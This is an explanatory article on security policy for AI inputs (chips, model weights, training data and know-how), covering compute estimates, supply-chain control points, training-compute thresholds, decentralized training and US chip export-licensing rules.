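# Security policy for widely available AI inputs: chips, model weights and data

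## The inputs to AI and how widely each is spread

Security policy for artificial intelligence (AI) inputs is the set of rules and technical measures that governments and companies use to try to control who can build or run AI systems. The inputs are computing power, trained models, data and technical know-how. The measures include export licences for chips, locks on a company's servers and the terms on which a laboratory shares a dangerous dataset. Some of the thinking comes from nuclear policy, where inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium. But the inputs to AI are far more common than weapons-grade material, and anyone who holds a model or dataset can copy it at almost no cost.

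### How the inputs combine

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". It adds people as a further input, because they collect the data, write the algorithms and manage the process. The resulting trained model is itself an input for anyone who wants to run it or build on it.

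Compute comes mainly from AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are the best known, but Google also designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Computing work is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single multiplication or addition. Engineers rate a chip in FLOP per second and measure a training run by its total FLOP, so it helps to check whether the limit in a rule is a speed or a total.

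Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, the model weights. To train a language model, developers start with random weights and feed in text. At each step the training program has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A common approximation gives the cost:

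training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model of one trillion weights on ten trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard of comparison, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second during training, so 100,000 of them would take about 17 days. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which proportionally reduces the computation needed. After this initial training, developers usually refine the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset or adjusting its weights based on people's ratings of its answers.

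Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. Each token takes roughly two FLOP per weight, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, one thirty-billionth of the training run. Inference for a popular service still takes a lot of compute in total. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes databases on AI hardware and models.

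### The stock of chips

AI chips differ so much in power that a plain count of them is a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts them into H100-equivalents: it divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit rests on paper specifications, and real performance varies with the task. (US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance, which also takes in the bit length of each operation.)

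By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the computing power sold by then also came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two figures match by coincidence, because the stock includes chips both weaker and stronger than an H100. Not all of these chips were running. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025; if it takes two, about 12 million were. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. All of these figures are estimates drawn from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two.

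A rule that names a fixed quantity of computing power will cover more and more buyers unless someone revises it. The capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything the industry had sold up to the end of 2025. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million, Epoch AI reported the same month.

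Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, fabricates nearly all the leading ones, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips' finest features.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google held about a quarter, or five million H100-equivalents, while Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents may have been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese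 share to roughly 8%. By location, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. When compute is counted by user instead, the median estimates for December 2025 were 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Together the five used about 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the total then in operation. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running published models, and other uses such as social media recommendation systems. An authority that tracked only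 chip sales would see Microsoft and Amazon buying chips but learn little about which developers were training what.

### Weights, data and know-how

A model's weights are stored as a file whose size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. One trillion weights take up two terabytes at 16 bits, one terabyte at 8 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits, a compression that loses some accuracy. The one-terabyte file fits on an ordinary external drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it anywhere in a little over two hours. A model with eight billion weights at 4 bits takes up only four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

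Anyone who obtains the file still needs chips to run the model, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights. At the H100's release price of $34,000, 13 chips cost about $440,000 and can serve a few users, but not the general public. Training the same model took 100,000 chips for 17 days in the example above. Limits on chips can therefore stop a small group from training such a model but not from running it.

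Model weights can be closed or open. Developers keep closed weights private and sell access to the model's answers. The large cloud companies also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, so a developer's security depends partly on its partners. Anyone can download, run and alter open weights. Hugging Face, the main site for such downloads, passed one million listed models in September 2024, but many were small models or lightly modified copies of others, so the count overstates the number of distinct capable models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

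Training data is harder to measure. Much of it comes from the public internet, where any developer with enough storage can collect it. Developers also pay people to write examples and grade answers; Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for that market in 2023. According to the *AI Index Report*, text generated by other models has not replaced real data in the first stage of training, but careful data selection can compensate for much smaller scale. The report gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers pruned, deduplicated and curated their data. It matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights. The size of a dataset is therefore a weak guide to its value. Sastry and colleagues also warn of narrow models that need little compute but still have dangerous capabilities. For those models, a specialised dataset may be the hardest input to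 get.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, examines know-how, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. This knowledge sits in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can pass to an outsider in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It can also substitute for hardware, so a country that is short of chips gains from a leaked method much as it would from a shipment of chips. For example, the 2017 research that produced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier work, but the transformer greatly increased what developers could get from both.

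### Four properties compared

Sastry and colleagues contrast AI hardware, which is physical, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's use doesn't leave less for others. The inputs also differ in how visible they are and how likely they are to be recovered.

| Input | Can a holder copy it? | Can outsiders see it? | Does one party's use prevent another's? | Can anyone recall it? |
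|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | Large clusters yes, a few chips no | Yes | Only by seizure or a built-in remote lock; a landlord can end a rental at once |
| Closed weights | Yes, almost free | No | No | Not after a theft |
| Open weights | Yes, almost free | The publication yes, private use no | No | No; downloaded copies remain |
| Training data | Yes, cheaply | Public sources yes, private collections no | No | Not once others hold it |
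| Know-how | Yes, by telling or showing | Published methods yes, trade secrets no | No | No |

The favourable entries for chips hold only at industrial scale. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone. A cluster of 100,000 chips therefore needs about 200 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from a power company or a satellite. The 13 chips that can run a stolen trillion-weight model are much easier to hide, because they draw only about as much power as a dozen microwave ovens.

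Recalling these inputs is also less effective than it appears. A government can seize chips inside its own borders, but once they are abroad it must rely on the authorities there or on a hardware feature that lets the maker disable them. A thief who returns stolen weights may have kept a copy, and nobody can prove that none remain.

### What securing an input is for

Four aims run through the debate, and they set different standards of success.

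Governments may want to deny an input to a rival state. Controls can still be largely effective for this purpose if some of the input gets through, because what matters is the total the rival obtains. A few thousand smuggled chips would help a rival, but would not close the gap when the world stock is many millions. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could give Chinese companies the millions of chips needed to significantly close it.

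Preventing theft leaves less room for error, because a stolen copy works as well as the original and a single theft is therefore a complete failure. It mainly concerns closed weights and unpublished know-how, and it protects the developer that paid for them and the country that hopes to keep a lead. It does not affect models that are already public.

The threat from criminals and terrorists depends on whether a single small group can obtain a capable enough model or a hazardous enough dataset. Such a group needs few chips and can rent them, so controls on bulk sales do little to stop it. Sastry and colleagues concede that small-scale uses of compute that pose major risks will probably need other approaches.

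States may also want to check compliance with an agreement, such as a promise not to train models above a certain size. To do this, they need inputs that others can see and count, whether or not those inputs are scarce. This goal can conflict with denying other countries access to inputs. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Huawei developed its chips through a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Chips that a country makes for itself don't appear in other countries' export records, so they are harder for an outside inspector to count.

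Several kinds of organization can act on these aims. Governments license exports, set security standards and prosecute smugglers and thieves. Chip makers choose their customers and decide what security features go into the hardware, while cloud firms decide who may rent and can cut a customer off. Developers either guard their models' weights or publish them. Sites such as Hugging Face choose which models and datasets to host and can take them down, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies. Sastry and colleagues use the word "policymaker" for company executives and standards bodies as well as for lawmakers, and the pattern of ownership supports this broad use, since one company can hold several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns more computing power than any other company, rents part of it out and trains its own models. A rule that made cloud firms report on their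 customers would require Google to report on Anthropic, which rents Google's chips and competes with its models.

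## Choosing which input to control and at what point

Anyone designing a security policy for AI inputs must first choose a control point, a stage in the making or use of an input at which an organization can observe, refuse or set conditions on access. A control point is useful only if the harm the policy is meant to prevent depends on the input, so that people who cannot get it have no easy substitute, and if some company or government can find out who has the input and keep others from getting it.

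### Why compute is the usual choice

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has both features, at least for the most advanced models. Between 2010 and early 2023, the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers kept buying more chips to make up the difference, because larger runs reliably produced better models.

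Four properties make compute practical to control. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs a big building, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is highly concentrated. But a satellite image can reveal only a data centre, not the programs running inside it, so an authority also needs reports from the operator.

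The other inputs do worse than compute on these tests. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four and trained models "low" on detectability and quantifiability. Satellites can't detect a copied file of weights, and the file's size is a poor guide to what the model can do. Developers can exclude people from a model only until someone steals or publishes it. But few developers hold the most capable models, so Sastry and colleagues rate trained models "high" on concentration, and a government has a short list of companies to work with.

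Data rates "low" on detectability and concentration, because so much of it is public, and "medium" on the other two criteria. An unpublished dataset that only a few laboratories can produce is a better candidate for control than this rating suggests. Know-how falls under two headings, algorithms and talent. Algorithms rate "low" on detectability and excludability, because nobody can withdraw a published method. Governments can refuse visas to skilled people, but civil liberties rightly limit this, and nobody has a good measure of talent. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and date from early 2024.

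A government could instead wait and regulate how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but think them insufficient for the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on so few chips that an authority is unlikely to find every copy. Small deployments can also do great harm, because someone who uses a model to design a pathogen needs to run it only briefly and can then share the design widely.

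### The supply chain, stage by stage

AI chips pass through a long series of specialised firms. Chip factories use lithography machines to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Packaging plants mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Server makers put several chips, often eight, into one machine, and data-centre operators connect thousands of these machines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many of these steps, fewer than the number that make comparable nuclear goods.

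| Stage | How many firms | Who can observe or refuse | How buyers or users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One for extreme ultraviolet (ASML) | ASML; the Dutch government | Make chips on older machines, less efficiently |
| Chip fabrication | One dominant (TSMC), a few rivals | The factory; its government | Order through a front company; build domestic factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three main makers | The makers; their governments | Stockpile; develop a domestic supplier |
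| Chip design | One leader (Nvidia), a handful of others | The designer; export authorities | Buy chips just below the legal limit; buy from resellers |
| Servers | About a dozen large makers, many resellers | The maker or reseller | Use shell companies; re-export the machines |
| Data centres | About 140 sites above 100 megawatts in 2023 | Owners; power companies; planning authorities | Hide chips in other industrial sites; use many small sites |
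| Cloud rental | A few giants, many smaller firms | The cloud company | Give a false identity; split work between providers |
| Closed weights | Perhaps ten developers at the frontier | The developer and its cloud partners | Steal the file |
| Hosting sites for open weights | One main site (Hugging Face), several others | The site | Use another site or share files directly |
| Paid access to models | The developers, cloud partners and resellers | The seller | Open false accounts; buy through a reseller |

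Some of these market positions are weaker than they appear. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs (the graphics processors that most developers use for AI) at over 90%, but that figure excludes other types of chip, such as Google's fast-growing TPUs. Controls can also weaken the concentration they rely on, because a country that cannot buy a component has a reason to make its own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which chip-making is concentrated enough to support new controls is getting shorter.

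Controls at the top of the chain are easy to apply because few firms are involved, but they are imprecise and slow. ASML cannot tell whether chips from one of its machines will train a language model or forecast the weather. Withholding a machine reduces chip output in later years but does not affect the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Sellers further down the chain can judge individual customers and cut one off within minutes, but there are more of these sellers and each is easier to deceive.

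Cloud rental falls between these extremes. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing, and that these records would support basic monitoring. But each company sees only its own customers, and nobody combines the records, so a customer that one company turns away, or that wants to stay below a reporting limit, can divide its work among several.

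The right stage to control therefore depends on the aim. Controls at the upper stages suit a government trying to hold back a rival state. A small criminal group needs few chips, so the relevant stages for stopping it are rental, hosting and paid access, where controls are easiest to evade.

### Training-compute thresholds

Governments also use compute to decide which models deserve attention. A training-compute threshold is a total number of FLOP above which a developer has extra duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, passed in September 2025,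 uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

At the speed assumed in the earlier example (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second), one H100 does about 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP thus takes 10,000 of these chips about a month, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 chips about as long.

A compute threshold is meant to catch potentially dangerous models before anyone knows what they can do. Belfield concedes that regulating particular capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training or even after release, whereas they know their planned compute in advance. A threshold also spares smaller developers, since only a few companies can afford training runs large enough to exceed it.

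Ansari doubts three assumptions behind the EU threshold: that someone can reliably measure training compute, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so. Neither the EU nor the United States has built an independent way to check the figures that developers report. A developer could also stay under the threshold by distillation (training its model on another model's outputs) or by splitting a training run between jurisdictions.

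Setting a compute threshold is difficult because one trend favours raising it and another favours lowering it. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fixed threshold catches more developers over time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figures, and much larger runs have since become common. Belfield therefore expects thresholds to rise so that they cover only a few frontier systems. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators adjust the threshold when broad capability tests show that a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

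Raising the threshold suits a government that wants early notice of the most advanced models, while lowering it suits one that wants to keep supervising a particular dangerous capability. However, lowering it subjects more and more developers to the policy, and most of their models may be harmless.

### Rising efficiency

The most serious objection to compute controls is that developers need less compute each year to reach the same result. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a standard general-knowledge exam, although both took about the same compute to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

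If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C ÷ gᵗ after t years. A capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 100,000 H100s running for a month. If efficiency triples each year, in three years it will need 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 3,700 H100s for a month. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it will need 10²⁶ ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 460 H100s for a month. At the H100's release price, 460 chips cost about $16 million, and the cost will fall further as chips deliver more computing power per dollar.

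Published estimates of g differ widely. The standard reference is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the compute needed in the first stage of training halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

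Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) compared models directly and found annual reductions in compute of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but described the method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of about 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours international limits on AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was 16 times a year and a weighted average was about 60. Its author expects about 20 times over the following year, with an interval of 2 to 200.

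| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | FLOP needed after three years for a capability that now needs 10²⁶ | Months until the need falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the Epoch AI and MIRI intervals | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 |
| 3× | Close to the 2024 study's central estimate | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| 6× | Near the top of the 2024 study's range | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 |
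| 20× | MIRI's expectation for one year | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted average | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 |

The last column shows how long a threshold stays effective. If a regulator sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to catch a capability that currently needs 10²⁶, the tenfold margin lasts about two years at the older rate of progress and one year at Epoch AI's best guess. A threshold with no margin begins to miss the capability almost at once. At either rate, a number fixed in statute will be out of date before most legislatures can revise it. The EU can act more quickly because the European Commission can change its threshold without a full new law.

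The higher rates probably cannot continue for three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would in three years need less than the roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. The estimates also rest on few data points, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests used for comparison.

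Evidence also suggests that small developers do not get the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more as runs get larger. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise finds that some improvements bring little or no benefit in small runs.

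This weakens the objection without removing it. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about modern training runs depend on a very long extrapolation. A run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is still large enough to benefit from these changes but falls below the EU threshold.

Much of the followers' fast progress may also depend on the leaders' own models. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for a good part of the gain, and some of that data comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If followers rely on distillation, limiting it would make compute thresholds last longer.

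### Compute at the time of use, and small models

Training compute also doesn't measure the capability that users gain by running a model for longer. A model can work through a problem in many steps, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2023 estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. If the trade-off also works in reverse, a developer could stay below the EU threshold by training with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and make up the lost capability by using ten times as much compute on each answer.

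The extra computation still needs chips, so controls on selling and renting them continue to matter. Sastry and colleagues point out that authorities can at least identify who has the largest capacity for running models. That helps against a state or company running millions of copies, but does little against someone using extra compute on one difficult task. Using a thousand times the usual compute on the thousand-token answer from the earlier example would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 13 chips that hold the model could do that in under seven minutes at training speed, or somewhat longer in practice, which is too small a job for any cloud company to notice.

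Small specialised models are even harder to control because they need little compute at any stage. Executive Order 14110 tried to deal with this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A hundred H100s can do a run of that size in a month while using about as much power as a large shop, so a regulator would struggle to detect a developer who ignored the rule. It is probably better to control the specialised data, or the laboratory equipment and materials that a would-be attacker needs after using the model.

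### Training across many sites

Compute is detectable mainly because developers train large models in one place. In the standard method, groups of chips work on different portions of the data, then average their weight adjustments before any group starts the next step. Data centre links carry this exchange at hundreds of gigabits per second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at that speed the standard method would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion weights.

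Researchers have found several ways to reduce communication between sites during training. With DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its changes to the model. Sites can also compress the changes, or send only the largest. Another approach divides the model's layers between machines, so each machine needs to hold only part of the model.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. The companies are further along. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, this method averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch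 AI describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Such large sites remain easy to see. A regulator would mainly have to ensure that companies report compute for the whole run rather than for each building.

Community training is a greater problem because the participants may have no common owner and no large building. The FLOP figures below are calculated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

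| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone, including owners of consumer chips |

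*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed to the run. An average round had about 24 active participants and used updates from about 17 of them. Participants compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 and spent only 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of training. The model scored 67.1% on the same general-knowledge exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. That is a real achievement for training over ordinary internet connections, but Llama 2 was far behind the frontier by 2026. Each participant also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so controls on advanced chips would still have affected who could join.

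*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Cruz claims in *Orion-100B* that an early run of a 100-billion-weight model on scattered Nvidia A100 chips reached about 65% of data-centre speed. This is the developer's own figure, and fast training in an early run does not show that the finished model will be good.

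All these runs are far below the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute in the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of that in California's. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that internet training used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional runs, but that its compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If that rate held from Covenant-72B onwards, a community run would pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about a year and California's 10²⁶ in just under two.

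Finding enough participants for community training may be harder than the engineering. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A training project of that size would cross the EU threshold but remain well short of the frontier. Training over many machines also wastes some compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result. Epoch AI doubts that community training will catch up with the frontier this decade, but expects it to limit the size of model that can be controlled by rules that rely on large data centres.

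Community runs still have some control points. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage they rented from Cloudflare, an internet services company, which could have closed their accounts. In the Pluralis-8B run, a central service decided which machines could join. But the developers have published Agora's code, so if someone shut that service down, another group could start its own.

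## Restricting the sale of chips

Governments restrict chip sales mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain places or buyers. US controls matter most, because Nvidia and most of its rivals are American companies. US controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over goods made abroad with US software or equipment, and TSMC's factories in Taiwan depend on both. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences.

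### The licensing procedure

An exporter begins by classifying the product. The US control list has one entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, and another for computers that contain them, 4A090. The main test is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

Multiplying by the bit length lets officials compare chips that work best with different number formats. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

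A data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some smaller chips also need one if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise a company could sell several small chips, each under the limit, for customers to connect.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
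|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

TPP does not include memory speed, but inference depends on it because the chip must keep fetching the model's weights. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's TPP but faster memory, so it runs trained models much better than you would expect from its TPP. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

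The exporter then checks the destination. Licence requirements covered about 40 countries before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the bureau then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk of diversion there. The strictest treatment applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

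An exporter needs a licence, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. The exporter must trace ownership to the top of the corporate group, check whether the buyer is on the government's blacklists and rule out military use.

If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the bureau, which consults other agencies. Officials refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, but they assess those under "case-by-case review" without presuming refusal.

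The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. AMD's MI325X is just under the two technical limits, while Nvidia's B200 is well above them.

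The applicant must show that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US users. It must describe the buyer's physical security and its know-your-customer checks, which should keep military users from reaching the chips over a network. It must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out computing power needs the bureau's agreement to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application.

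A volume cap limits the total processing performance (TPP) of a product that can go to China and Macau to half the TPP shipped to US users since the product's launch. If a million H200s have gone to US users, up to 500,000 can go to China. The cap applies to each product, not to China's total supply. Each eligible chip has its own allowance, which grows with US sales of that chip.

Every shipment must have a sample tested in the United States by an independent laboratory that is headquartered there and has no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory measures the chip's TPP, memory and connections to other chips, so it can catch a product that is more powerful than the licence allows. The tests cannot show where the chips will go afterwards. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to the bureau before shipping, records the shipment in the government's export database and keeps its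 files for five years.

Conditions on how a chip is used are harder to enforce than conditions on the chip itself, because the seller gets most of its information from the buyer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist.

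Under the January rule, case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of approval for chips going to a data centre in Shanghai than to one in Malaysia, where it would still face a presumption of denial.

### How the US rules changed

The first broad controls came in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. A chip needed a licence if it reached 4,800 on much the same measure as TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, and sold them to China without a licence.

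In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls, and added the test of performance density. It also began considering where the buyer's parent company was based. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the bureau did not specify whether a Chinese company could rent chips abroad. Data centres in south-east Asia grew quickly to meet demand for these rentals.

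The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic semiconductor industry.

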